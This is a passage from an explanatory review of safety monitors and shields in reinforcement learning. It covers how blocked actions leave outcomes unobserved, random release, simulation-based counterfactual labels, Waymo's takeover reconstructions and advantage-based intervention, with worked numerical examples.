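A monitor may flag a turn because the log contains many collisions after such turns, or because it contains hardly any such turns. A range of possible risks separates these cases better than a single score. In the earlier example, the fast turn has a risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, so a pessimistic monitor blocks the turn and an optimistic one allows it.

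If the true risk is 15%, the pessimistic monitor is wrong and stays wrong, as with any untested false alarm, because the actions it blocks have no known outcome. The optimistic monitor is wrong if the true risk is 25%, but every turn it allows provides evidence that can correct the error.

This correction can still require many collisions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for such ranges, puts each end of the range √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) from its middle after n turns, where δ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true risk. With δ = 0.1, the robot needs about 600 turns before a range centred on 25% excludes 20%. About 150 of those turns would end in a collision.

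### Pessimism in learned critics and shields

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* builds pessimism into the training of a safety critic. In addition to the usual error in the critic's recursion, the training minimises

α · (average score of logged actions − average score of the policy's actions),

where α sets the strength of the effect. The policy's actions are those that the agent's current policy would choose in the logged states. This term raises their scores and lowers the scores of the actions in the log. If the policy proposes what the log already contains, the two averages roughly cancel out. But if the robot has just begun to favour fast turns and the log contains few of them, their scores rise above what the evidence supports.

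The agent draws an action from its policy and draws again if the critic's risk score is above the threshold. After up to 100 draws, it takes the lowest-scoring action that passes, or the lowest-scoring action overall if none passes. Read literally, both rules choose the lowest-scoring candidate, so the threshold makes little difference once the agent has drawn all 100. Because the agent always acts, the log keeps growing even if every action scores above the threshold. But the new outcomes come from actions that already looked safest, so a safe action that the critic wrongly rejects, such as a fast turn, may never be tried.

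The method was tested in five simulated tasks, including a walking robot and an arm that must push a block without toppling it. It reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. A stricter limit on failures led to fewer failures but slower learning. Even with a limit of zero, the agents failed quite a few times, mostly early in training when the critic was inaccurate. The critic learns only from a signal that a failure has occurred, so the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can predict failures.

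A pessimistic shield can also use evidence collected before it blocks anything, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In one version of that method, engineers need to know only the smallest probability that a possible transition can have, not which transitions are possible. If that minimum is 1%, for example, a possible transition has less than a 1% chance of staying unseen in 500 tries, but there is no such assurance for an action with very few samples.

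### Optimism and the first mistake

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, took the opposite approach with a shield that starts with an empty table and allows every action. Whenever an action turns out to be catastrophic, the system adds the state and action to the table, and the shield blocks that action in that state from then on. If the labels are correct, this shield never blocks a safe action, and no agent makes the same catastrophic mistake twice.

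The difficult part is deciding which action to label as the mistake. A car may already be certain to crash several steps before it does, so blocking the last action would not help. Shperberg and colleagues assume the agent learns immediately which action was the mistake. They suggest that a simulator could find it by running backwards from the crash, or experts could identify it, as they do after aviation accidents.

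One test of the shield used a grid where lava occasionally covers some tiles. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava. It can't see the lava, only a code for the current arrangement, so a mistake in one arrangement provides no warning about another. Only the shielded agent quickly learned the best route. An ordinary learning agent and a risk-averse one both ended up mostly standing still to avoid the penalty. The risk-averse agent made fewer mistakes than the shielded one, but only because it almost never moved.

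When ten agents shared one table, they learned the best route about ten times faster than agents with separate tables, and they made fewer mistakes as a group. A fleet of warehouse robots could share a table too, so each kind of mistake would happen once in the fleet instead of once per robot.

In these experiments, whether an action was catastrophic did not depend on chance. If it did, the same table would greatly overestimate an action's risk after one accident. For example, if a fast turn has a 3% risk of collision and the warehouse accepts 5%, the robot would make the turn about 33 times on average before the first collision, and the shield would then block it forever. An exact table also can't generalize to new situations, which is why the table-based shield in the experiments of Bethell and colleagues never blocked anything.

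*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that treats an action as safe where its model has no record of it, but also generalises from past mistakes. The system stores every sequence of actions as a branching tree and merges points that appear to behave alike. If an action caused harm at one point, the shield also blocks it at all the points merged with it.

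The standard algorithm merges two points unless the data contradict the merge, which early in training leads the shield to block many safe actions. Waga and colleagues' system merges two points only if the same long sequence of events has followed both in the data.

This optimistic shield was compared with training without a shield and with safe padding, an existing, more pessimistic method. Safe padding considers a state safe only if no available action could lead to harm. In many states, this rule leaves the agent with no safe action, and the agent then explores as if it had no protection. The optimistic shield led to the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven test tasks. In a car-racing task, it led to about 77% fewer such episodes than training without a shield and about 70% fewer than safe padding.

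The shield also improved the final controller in most tasks. In a taxi task, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% without a shield to 100% with it. But the share fell from 80% to 73% in a grid task with two robots, and the final controller was also worse in a simulated pavement task. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield generalised too broadly there and blocked useful exploration. Optimism about untried actions doesn't prevent such false alarms, because the model treats the blocked action as one that has already failed.

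They prove that the shield eventually blocks all unsafe actions if the agent tries every action the shield allows and the episodes are long enough. The proof does not guarantee that the shield will eventually allow every safe action. They acknowledge that blocking can keep the data incomplete even in the long run.

### A pessimistic shield with random steps

Brorholt and colleagues tested pessimism, optimism and deliberate release in the same system. Their shield starts without data, and training works as follows.

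1. Before the first episode, the system computes a shield from very wide ranges.
2. At each step, the agent takes a completely random action with a probability of 5%, even if the shield forbids that action. Otherwise, it takes the action it values most among those the shield allows.
3. The system counts where each action led, including the random ones.
4. After every 1,000 episodes, it narrows the ranges and recomputes the shield.

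The shield allows an action if the agent could still stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability, even under the worst probabilities in the ranges. If no action meets this standard, it allows any action whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest.

The agent acts at random in 5% of its steps, so any particular blocked action gets through less often than that. In a state with four possible actions, the agent picks each one at random in 1.25% of its steps, and a path that requires three blocked actions in a row would come up only about twice in a million tries. The random steps also include actions that the data have already shown to be dangerous.

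Brorholt and colleagues trained agents in five small simulated worlds and repeated each configuration 100 times. The final policies under the standard settings performed as follows.

| World | Task | Reward | Chance of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Keep a vertical distance from a passing plane | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Reach a goal behind a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Reach a goal without falling into a hole | 57.05 | 3.6% |
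| Crossroads | Choose between a safe road and a better-paid, risky one | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The uncertainty reduced the agent's reward in the gravity world. With a shield that had access to the true probabilities, the agent earned a reward of 19.86 and had a 4.5% chance of an unsafe episode. With the learned shield, it was about as safe but earned less than half as much. Without a shield, it earned 30.35 and crashed in nearly every episode.

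In most of the worlds, the learned shield led to about as many violations during training as the shield with the true probabilities. For the first 1,000 episodes, before the first update, almost every action looked unsafe, so the learned shield mostly relied on its fallback rule. With so little data, all actions probably looked about equally bad over 100 steps. If so, the fallback rule would have allowed most of them, making this period close to an observe-only phase.

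The results for different update intervals fit this explanation. When the system updated the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the chance of an unsafe episode rose from 4.5% to 9.7% in the antlion world and from 8.3% to 12.9% in the aircraft world. In the antlion world, the reward also fell from 5.27 to −10.74. But no interval was best in every world. In the gravity world, the more frequent updates removed all unsafe episodes, although the reward fell to −2.32.

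The random steps outside the shield made a clear difference in the antlion and gravity worlds. When Brorholt and colleagues instead restricted the random steps to actions that the shield allowed, the agents eventually stopped trying new actions after the shield had found one acceptable route. In these two worlds, they missed more promising routes. In some of the other worlds, the restriction had no significant effect on the reward because the first route was already good enough.

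In the aircraft world, a pessimistic shield led to a less safe final policy than an optimistic one. The agent found an imperfect route early, and its repeated visits narrowed the ranges along that route. Unexplored alternatives kept their wide ranges and looked more dangerous in the worst case, so the pessimistic shield kept the agent on the imperfect route even where a safer one might have existed. The optimistic shield let the agent try the alternatives until experience showed that they were dangerous.

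Using a single best estimate instead of a range still requires choosing a default. Brorholt and colleagues also tested an estimator that initially treats all possible outcomes of an action as equally likely. If a fast turn can end only in a collision or a safe exit, its initial estimated risk is 50%. With their settings, this estimate would fall to 5% after 162 turns without a collision. In the antlion world, the agent with this estimator almost never left the area around its starting point.

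The five worlds have between 202 and 2,000 states, and the system is given the possible transitions from the start. The results therefore show that limited release can correct a learned shield in small worlds, but they don't show how well it would work for a robot with cameras. To improve the method, Brorholt and colleagues suggest directing the random steps towards actions with little data and starting with an optimistic shield that gradually becomes stricter.

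### How much to release as evidence accumulates

Learning theorists call learning from one-sided feedback "apple tasting", a name from Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. Someone sorting apples can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it, so they never learn whether the ones they threw away were good.

A simple calculation shows how the release rate should depend on the length of use. Suppose a monitor would make at most M mistakes in total if it saw the outcome of every action. Such limits exist for some learning rules if one of the candidate rules is always right. The monitor judges T actions, releases flagged ones at the rate e, and learns only from the outcomes it sees. Each false alarm has a probability e of being exposed, so the expected number of false alarms is at most M/e. The system releases at most eT flagged actions on average, and in the worst case all of them cause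 harm. The sum

M/e + eT

is smallest when e = √(M/T).

With 100,000 actions and M = 10, the best rate is 1%, which allows up to 1,000 false alarms and up to 1,000 harmful releases. If one harmful release is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best rate falls to 0.1%, with up to 10,000 false alarms and 100 harmful releases. These are worst-case limits, and a real monitor should do better. As the number of actions T grows, the rate falls, but the total number of releases rises with the square root of T. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* similarly proves that total failures grow at most with the square root of the number of steps if the limit on failures tightens at the right speed.

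Wei calculated the best decision for each amount of evidence instead of using one rate throughout. In his model, accepting a case earns 1 − c if it succeeds and loses c if it fails, while rejecting it earns nothing. With c = 0.8, a designer who knew the true risk would accept any action with a risk below 20%. When the risk is uncertain, the designer should accept the next case if

p − c + γ · [p · V(after a success) + (1 − p) · V(after a failure)] > 0,

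where p is the estimated chance of success, γ is the discount factor, and V is the expected value of acting optimally from then on. The first part is the expected gain or loss from this case. The rest is the value of being able to make better decisions later.

Suppose the record for fast turns contains three safe turns and one collision, and γ is 0.99. The estimated risk is 25%, so one more turn has an expected loss of 0.05. But two safe turns in a row would bring the estimate below 20%, and this possibility alone makes the later decisions worth at least 1.96, so the monitor should allow the turn. If the record instead contains 300 safe turns and 100 collisions, the estimated risk is still 25%, but the true risk is very unlikely to be below 20%. Even perfect knowledge of the true risk would be worth less than 0.01, so the monitor should block the turn.

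A fixed threshold of 20% would block the turn in both cases. Wei also shows that the chance of acceptance should never reach zero if only the long-run average matters. This supports permanent random release for a monitor that will be in use indefinitely, but the model does not specify how large that chance should be.

### Several thresholds at once

Chen and colleagues used differences in strictness between human decision-makers to learn about cases that some of them reject. A designer can create such differences by running two copies of the same monitor with different thresholds, for example 0.05 and 0.10, and randomly assigning each proposed action to one of them. Actions with scores between 0.05 and 0.10 then go ahead half the time. Unlike disagreements between people, disagreements between the two copies depend only on the recorded score, so they can't reflect hidden information about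 danger.

Suppose 40 of the 100 flagged actions have scores in this band and 4 of those would cause harm. The system releases about 20 of them, of which 2 would be expected to cause harm. If the outcomes show that most of the blocks in the band are false alarms, the designer can raise both thresholds and test the next band. This approach keeps the expected harm low because it never releases the actions with the highest scores. But if the monitor has given a harmless kind of action a score of 0.9, the band may not reach that score for a long time.

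### The objection from irreversible harm

Random release looks indefensible if a collision could kill someone. In the log of 1,000 actions, a release rate of 10% would mean three expected deaths, and the resulting estimate could easily be off by half. These deaths would also be morally different from those caused by a miss, because the monitor had predicted the danger and the designer had decided in advance to ignore some of its warnings.

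A monitor that learns only from failures, like the critic in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, can't avoid them altogether. But this is a weak defence of letting doubtful actions through when other evidence is available. A supervisor's judgement or a model of the robot's braking distance can provide a label without an accident.

A better reply is that blocking can also cause harm. In the aircraft world, the pessimistic shield kept the agent on a more dangerous route because it had too little evidence about the alternatives. A rule against releasing flagged actions would not have made that agent safer. The argument requires comparing the harm from the releases with the harm that the corrected monitor would prevent, which a designer may not be able to do before seeing any outcomes. One simulated example also doesn't show how often blocking makes a system more dangerous.

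The designer can also consider releasing only actions that are unlikely to cause severe harm. The warehouse robot might test fast turns next to an empty shelf but never near a person. The chance of failing to stop in time may be similar in both places, so the tests could still improve the monitor's estimate for turns near people. But they would provide little evidence about dangers that exist only near people, such as someone stepping into the robot's path.

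The two-threshold method does not satisfy this condition by itself, because a low score means only that harm is unlikely, and the harm could still be severe. A turn near a person might score only 0.06, and the more lenient copy would then allow it. For any action that could kill someone, the release rate should be zero whatever the score. Some false alarms will then remain unless the designer can work out what a blocked action would have done without letting it happen.

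## Reconstructing what a blocked action would have done

One way to reconstruct the outcome of a blocked action is to simulate it. Suppose the warehouse has an exact software copy of the robot and everything around it. When the monitor blocks a fast turn, the real robot brakes, and the simulated robot makes the turn from the same position at the same speed. If the simulated robot hits the shelf, the counterfactual label is "harmful". In the log of 1,000 actions, simulating the 100 blocked ones would show that 30 were harmful and 70 were false alarms. Overlap would no longer matter, because every blocked action would have an outcome.

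Such a copy could provide better labels than an observe-only phase. A real turn happens only once, but the copy can repeat it a thousand times with different disturbances to estimate the risk. After the turn, the copy can continue with the agent alone, the monitored agent, or the backup policy, which gives a separate label for each. It can also show how an executed turn would have ended if a later block had not cut it short.

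Few machines have an exact copy. The methods that come closest work on software whose complete state a program can save and restore.

### Looking ahead in the game itself

The state of an Atari 2600 game consists of 128 bytes of memory and a few registers and timers, so a program can save it, try an action and then restore it. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) describes a shield that uses this to test actions in the game's emulator before the agent takes them.

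They first wrote 43 safety properties for the games. In *Assault*, for example, the player's gun must not overheat. Agents trained with some of the best methods available at the time all violated 24 of the 43. The shield ran the agent's own choices for a fixed number of steps, and if nothing unsafe happened, the agent went ahead. Otherwise, the shield returned to the saved state and searched for other sequences of actions. Among the actions that began at least one safe sequence, it chose the one the agent preferred. If it found no safe sequence, it let the agent's original action go ahead.

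With a look-ahead of five steps and no further training, two agents satisfied all the properties that Giacobbe and colleagues call shallow, where a violation always results from something the agent did in the last ten frames. Another result was less favorable: one agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield. A violation can come long after its cause, as in *Bowling*, where a bad throw misses the pins hundreds of frames after the ball leaves the player's hand. A longer look-ahead quickly requires too much computation, because the console allows 18 actions at each step, which gives up to 1.9 million sequences for five steps and 3.6 trillion for ten.

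This shield doesn't learn, but a designer could store its verdicts as labels for a monitor that does. The shield counts an action as safe if any safe sequence can follow it, so the monitor would learn the action's risk over only the next five steps, assuming the most careful possible play afterward.

### Returning a household robot to the decisive step

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses saved states to train an agent instead of a monitor. The agent, a vision-language model that takes images and text as input, controls a simulated household robot. The training data come from the agent's own mistakes.

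1. The agent attempts a task, such as cleaning dust off an electric fan.
2. Safety rules that come with the benchmark detect a violation. Some rules apply to a proposed action before the robot carries it out, such as wiping a running fan with a wet towel. Others apply to the final state, such as a tap left running.
3. A second model, GPT-4o, writes a short correction. If the violation appeared only at the end, it also identifies the step responsible.
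4. The simulator restores the environment to that step. The agent reads the correction and proposes another action, such as turning the fan off first.
5. The system deletes the correction and stores the original action and the alternative as a pair. A language model then discards pairs whose alternative is impossible to carry out, doesn't remove the hazard or makes sense only with the correction.

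Training makes the agent more likely to choose the safe action in each pair. Lee and colleagues used 475 pairs from 78 tasks. They tested the agent on 32 other tasks and on two larger sets of modified tasks.

| Test | Tasks completed, before → after training | Tasks completed safely, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 32 held-out tasks | 65.6% → 59.4% | 3.1% → 28.1% |
| Tasks with an added object | 89.9% → 81.9% | 5.1% → 35.5% |
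| Tasks with an unfamiliar target object | 80.3% → 69.4% | 4.8% → 46.9% |

On the 32 held-out tasks, safe completions rose from one to nine, while total completions fell from 21 to 19. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because Lee and colleagues also used those tasks to choose which version of the agent to test. The comparison at a single step seems to matter, because when they applied the same training formula to pairs of complete runs, which differ at many steps, the agent completed none of the 32 tasks safely.

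SafeBranch does not fully recover counterfactual labels. If a rule flags an action in advance, the robot never carries it out, even in the simulator. Wiping the running fan is labeled unsafe because the rule forbids it, whether or not it would have caused a shock. To find out whether the rule raises false alarms, the system would have to return to the saved state and run the forbidden action too.

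One comparison method ran doubtful actions. At each step, it saved the state, tried two candidate actions for one step each, and had the agent's own model score the resulting scenes for safety. It took about half a minute per decision and completed none of the 32 tasks safely. An exact copy of the state is therefore of little use if the test ends before the harm appears, or if whatever judges the result is unreliable.

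Lee and colleagues' second benchmark consisted of recordings, so they had no simulator to rewind. Instead, they compared the agent's alternatives with the correct actions in the recordings. Those labels depended on somebody's judgement, much like human guesses about hidden outcomes. Lee and colleagues have not tested the method on a physical robot. For irreversible hazards, they recommend collecting the data in simulation or stopping the action before it happens.

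### Predicting outcomes with a learned model

Where no simulator exists, a system can learn one from experience, as latent shielding did to generate its imagined trajectories. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) extends this approach and works out how accurate the learned model has to be.

Like latent shielding, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield measures the share of imagined sequences that stay safe, but a backup policy takes over if the share is too low. Small errors add up over long sequences, so the shield keeps its sequences short and uses a safety critic to estimate what would happen afterwards. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the method significantly reduced violations during training compared with other safety methods in a small set of Atari games.

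Suppose the shield should estimate the probability of staying safe to within ε, with at most a probability δ of a larger error. With a perfect model, it needs

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

imagined sequences. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 738. With a learned model, m must be four times as large, and the model must also be accurate. For sequences of n steps, the probability it gives to any event at the next step may be wrong by at most ε/n. Over ten steps, this allows an error of half a percentage point per step.

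More imagined sequences cost only computing time, but a more accurate model requires real experience. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how much experience is enough for a simple model that counts where each action has led. In each state, the agent must have tried every action that its policy chooses with more than a negligible probability at least

(|S|² / α²) · ln(2|A||S|/δ)

times, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and α the permitted error per step. With 100 states, four actions and α = 0.005, this comes to almost 4 billion tries per action. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer would usually be enough. But if the shield always blocks an action, the number of tries stops growing. The agent's policy may still propose the action, so the condition still applies to it, and the overlap problem returns inside the model.

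Latent shielding reduced this problem by leaving the shield off at first. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), by Goodall and Belardinelli, describes a closely related method without this delay. Its shielded agent also collects the experience that trains the model, so early in training an inaccurate model can block the actions that would have corrected it.

### Guardrails trained on simulated consequences

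Guardrails for language-model agents often evaluate the wording of a proposed action or its immediate effect. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) presents ReGuard, a guardrail that predicts later consequences. ReGuard is a small language model that takes a text description of the situation as input and learns both a monitor and a fallback policy from outcomes in a simulator.

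The monitor learns how close the system will come to failure after a given action. Let ℓ(s) be the margin of safety in state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for failure. Training uses the recursion

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min{ℓ(s′), max Q(s′, a′)},

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. The minimum makes the score reflect the closest approach to failure, and the maximum assumes that the safest available action comes next. The continuation policy is therefore the fallback policy.

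Because the simulator can run actions that the monitor would block, Pandya and colleagues could measure both false alarms and missed failures. In a simulated driving task, ReGuard rejected only 1% of the actions after which the best fallback policy could still have kept the car safe. But it recognised only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback policy failed, because it overestimated that policy's ability to recover. The researchers could not have measured false alarms so directly from real logs alone.

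In a simulated online shop, the guardrail had to keep a shopping cart under a $50 budget by removing up to five items. It succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o, while an untrained model of the same size succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few for a firm comparison. The labels are reliable because the program can calculate the total exactly, but Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many other agent tasks lack a simulator with such reliable safety signals.

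### Replaying the same situation

A simulation with random disturbances shows what usually happens after a fast turn. The counterfactual label for one particular turn depends on the condition of the floor and the robot at that moment. Counterfactual inference tries to keep these conditions fixed. It uses a causal model,

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, ξ_t),

where f determines the next state from the current state, the action and the chance factors ξ. The method has three steps: infer the chance factors from what happened, replace the action, and run the model again with the same factors.

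Suppose the monitor blocks a turn with a radius of 0.8 metres at 2 metres per second, and the robot brakes as hard as the floor allows and stops after 0.5 metres. From this, the designer can calculate a friction coefficient of about 0.41. The turn would have needed about 0.51, so the robot would have skidded. If the robot had stopped after 0.3 metres, the coefficient would have been about 0.68. The robot would then have turned without skidding, and the block would have been a false alarm if skidding was the only danger.

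Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, used this method in the opposite direction. Their agent carries out its own actions in a simulator, and the causal model reconstructs what would have happened under a safe default policy, such as full braking. This comparison defines harm. Let V be the severity of the worst safety violation that follows, with negative values if there is none. In simplified form,

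harm = max(0, V_agent − max(0, V_default)).

The agent causes harm only if its actions lead to a violation that the default policy would have avoided or made less severe. If the robot starts so close to a shelf that even full braking could not prevent a collision, the collision itself does not count as harm, but hitting the shelf harder than necessary does. A monitor designer using this definition would label a blocked turn "harmful" only if it would have ended worse than the default.

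Vaskov and colleagues define harm by comparing the outcomes of actions case by case before averaging. Suppose swerving and braking each lead to a collision 10% of the time, but never under the same conditions. Swerving then causes harm in 10% of cases, because braking would have prevented those collisions. Comparing only the average collision rates would suggest that swerving does no harm, because the two rates are equal.

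They trained agents in two simulated tasks and compared this constraint with eight other safety constraints. In the first task, a rover had to drive through a corridor with uncertain grip. The best harm-based version caused harm in 2% of test runs, compared with 3% to 10% under the other constraints. In the second, a tractor had to park a trailer, and the best harm-based version caused harm in 11% of runs, compared with 14% to 23%. But a different harm-based version did best in each task. The experiments also avoided the most difficult step, inferring the chance factors, because the program could read them directly from the simulator. A real braking manoeuvre may reveal the floor's grip, but not whether the robot's load would have shifted in the turn.

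### Simulated takeovers in Waymo's test cars

Outcomes are also missing in road tests of automated cars, where the test driver acts as the monitor. When the driver takes over, nobody sees what the software would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, which develops automated cars, reconstructed these outcomes. The data cover 6.1 million miles with a trained driver around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles without one in 2019 and 2020.

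For each takeover, Waymo ran the version of its software that the car had been using, giving it the recorded sensor data and the car's position and speed at that moment. At first, the simulation moved all other road users exactly as they had moved in reality. If the car's simulated path crossed one of theirs, a model of human behaviour replaced that person's recorded movement with an estimate of when and how they would have braked or swerved. Waymo had based this model on records of real collisions and near misses, with separate versions for groups such as cyclists, pedestrians and drivers of heavy trucks.

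More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Most takeovers had nothing to do with safety, so this figure is not a false-alarm rate. In total, Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, including very minor ones.

| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Some risk of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Some risk of injury, with an airbag deployed | 3 | 5 |
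| Total | 18 | 29 |

Schwall and colleagues initially counted 20 actual contacts and 27 simulated ones. They then reclassified two of the actual contacts as simulated because the simulation showed a more severe impact without the takeover.

The actual contacts alone would have been misleading, because the test drivers had apparently prevented many of the more dangerous collisions. Four of the 18 actual contacts carried some risk of injury, compared with 13 of the 29 simulated ones. Only one actual contact was between crossing or turning vehicles, but the simulations added 14.

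These labels depend heavily on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. The model gives one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers differ and are sometimes distracted. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some situations simulated without a collision might have ended in one. In one case, a car was coming towards the Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road. The researchers assumed that its driver was impaired and would not have reacted, so the simulation ended in a collision at 29 miles per hour.

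Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, made the simpler assumption that other vehicles do not react to the car. Before their simulated car used a learned policy to merge onto a highway, their system tested the policy in several imagined versions of the traffic. In each, a nearby vehicle braked, accelerated or kept its speed for one second. If too many versions ended in a collision, a conventional driving program took over. This reduced collisions considerably, but ignoring other vehicles' reactions can make a manoeuvre look more dangerous than it is.

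Waymo also used closed-course tests to check its simulations' assumptions about the car's own performance, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). The company considered neither simulation nor real driving sufficient alone. Driving without a test driver checks the simulations more directly, because nobody takes over. The 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles with a test driver amount to one per 133,000 miles, so about 0.5 would be expected in 65,000 driverless miles. There was one, but Schwall and colleagues chose the end of the driverless period to include it. One contact is too few to confirm or refute the simulations.

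### When the missing label returns as model error

A simulator can be right on average and still produce dangerous labels. Suppose it runs the 100 blocked actions from the warehouse log, missing 20% of the 30 harmful actions and wrongly predicting harm for 10% of the 70 harmless ones. It labels 24 + 7 = 31 actions "harmful", close to the true 30, but 13 of its labels are wrong. Of the 69 actions it labels "safe", 6 would have caused harm. If the monitor allowed these 69 actions from then on, 8.7% of them would cause harm, well above the limit of 5%.

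The errors are worse if they have a common cause. If the simulator omits wet floors, all 6 dangerous actions might be fast turns on wet floors, and retraining would teach the monitor that such turns are safe.

A learned model is likely to have errors of this kind for actions the monitor always blocks. If the robot has never turned faster than 2.0 metres per second, its model has to predict the outcome of a turn at 2.4 from slower turns. Thousands of simulated turns may all give similar results because they share the same mistake. Testing the model on executed turns would not reveal the mistake either.

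A physical model can avoid this problem when the same law applies to permitted and blocked actions. The robot can measure the floor's grip by braking and then calculate whether it would skid in a faster turn. It needs no record of fast turns, as long as no new effect appears at the higher speed. If the robot starts to tip over at 2.4 metres per second, a calculation based on grip alone will give the wrong label.

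When software can be reset to a saved state, the system can run the blocked action instead of extrapolating its outcome. This works for a game or a shopping cart because the saved state contains everything that affects the outcome. It works less well for sending an email, because a program can restore the mailbox but has to estimate how the recipient would have replied.

A designer can also collect data on blocked actions separately, for example on a closed course or in staged accidents like those in Recovery RL. The warehouse could record fast turns next to foam shelves and train the model on them before the monitor starts blocking. These data can stay useful as the agent's policy changes, because the policy doesn't affect where a given turn at a given speed leads. The data become outdated when the robot gets new tyres or starts to carry heavier loads.

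## Learning the value of stepping in rather than the harm of an action

Simulators and closed courses are meant to supply the outcome that a block has hidden, but a designer may not need that outcome for every blocked turn. The decision to step in depends on whether stepping in leads to less harm on average than staying out. A drug trial similarly measures how much a treatment helps on average, even though nobody sees how a treated patient would have done without the drug.

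Suppose the warehouse robot approaches a shelf at 2 metres per second 200 times, and a coin toss decides each time whether the monitor makes it brake or lets it turn. The robot collides in 12 of the 100 approaches where it turns and in 2 of the 100 where it brakes, so braking prevents about 10 collisions per 100 approaches, give or take 7. Nobody knows which of the braked approaches would have ended in a collision without braking, but the monitor can brake in the next 10,000 approaches without a label for any of them, as long as conditions stay the same.

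This comparison also includes the harm that blocking causes. Suppose a robot's proposed turn has a risk of 12%, but braking on that floor ends in a collision 15% of the time. A monitor that scores only the turn blocks it, while one that compares the two options lets the robot turn.

### Comparing an action with the backup policy

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, built a method called SAILR around such a comparison. Its monitor estimates Q_b(s, a), the risk of failure if the agent takes action a once and the backup policy b acts from then on. It then subtracts the risk of handing control to the backup policy at once:

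A(s, a) = Q_b(s, a) − Q_b(s, b).

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of difference an advantage. Here a positive advantage A means extra danger, and the backup policy takes over when A exceeds a threshold η.

If a fast turn has a risk of 0.12 and immediate braking a risk of 0.02, the advantage is 0.10. This exceeds the threshold η = 0.05, so the robot brakes. If the robot is already sliding towards the shelf, the risks might be 0.95 for the turn and 0.93 for braking. The advantage is then 0.02, so the agent keeps control. A safety critic with a fixed risk limit would block the turn even though braking hardly helps. Wagener and colleagues argue that such critics can be too conservative in these states, where the agent might as well explore.

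### An episode that ends at the override

SAILR trains the agent on a modified task in which any action the monitor overrides ends the episode with a penalty. In the real environment, the backup policy takes over after an override, but the agent's training data record the proposed action, the penalty and the end of the episode. The agent therefore never receives a reward for braking that it did not propose, and nobody has to guess what the proposed turn would have done, because the modified task defines its outcome.

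The penalty makes an override worse for the agent than a failure, which earns no reward. An agent that learns the best policy for the modified task therefore never triggers an override, as long as every state has at least one allowed action. The advantage rule guarantees this, because the least risky action is never more dangerous than the backup policy. After training, the designer can remove the monitor.

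The guarantees rest on a few assumptions. The designer knows which states are unsafe, the agent cannot recover from them, and the backup policy is probably safe from the starting state, though not necessarily from everywhere else. Without the monitor, the trained agent's risk of failure is then at most

Q_b(start, b) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Here ε is how far the agent falls short of the best policy in the modified task, and γ is the discount factor. The term σ limits how far the estimated risk of any action may fall below the value given by the critic's recursion.

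The guarantee divides the threshold by 1 − γ because an agent can take a small extra risk at every step. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 can add as much as 10 percentage points to the total risk. In one experiment, Wagener and colleagues used a threshold of 0.08 with the same γ, which gives a limit of 8. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out in that setting. It can be informative for a threshold of zero, which they also used.

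The reward that the agent gives up, compared with the best policy, is at most

2P/(1 − γ) + ε,

where P is the chance that the monitor would have overridden the best policy at some point. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the total reward is at most 100. A 10% chance of an override could then cost up to 20 points, and above 50% the formula no longer limits the loss.

False alarms affect the guarantees only through P, which the designer cannot calculate from the log because it depends on how the best policy would use the blocked actions. Overestimating an action's risk does not weaken the safety guarantee. A well-trained agent also stops proposing blocked actions, so its log contains almost no overrides, whether the monitor's rule was right or far too strict.

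### What could teach the monitor its advantage

Each override in the real environment provides evidence about the risk of handing control to the backup policy. Comparing that risk with the risk of the proposed action also requires evidence from carrying out the action.

However, the action needs to last only one step, because the definition assumes that the backup policy acts afterwards. In the earlier example of three continuation policies, a fast turn had a 22% risk if the agent acted alone and a 2% risk if the backup policy took over at once. A designer who wants to test blocked turns for SAILR could let the robot start each turn and then make it brake, with much less risk than in an observe-only phase. The log already records the backup policy taking over after allowed actions that came just before an override, but it has no such records for blocked actions.

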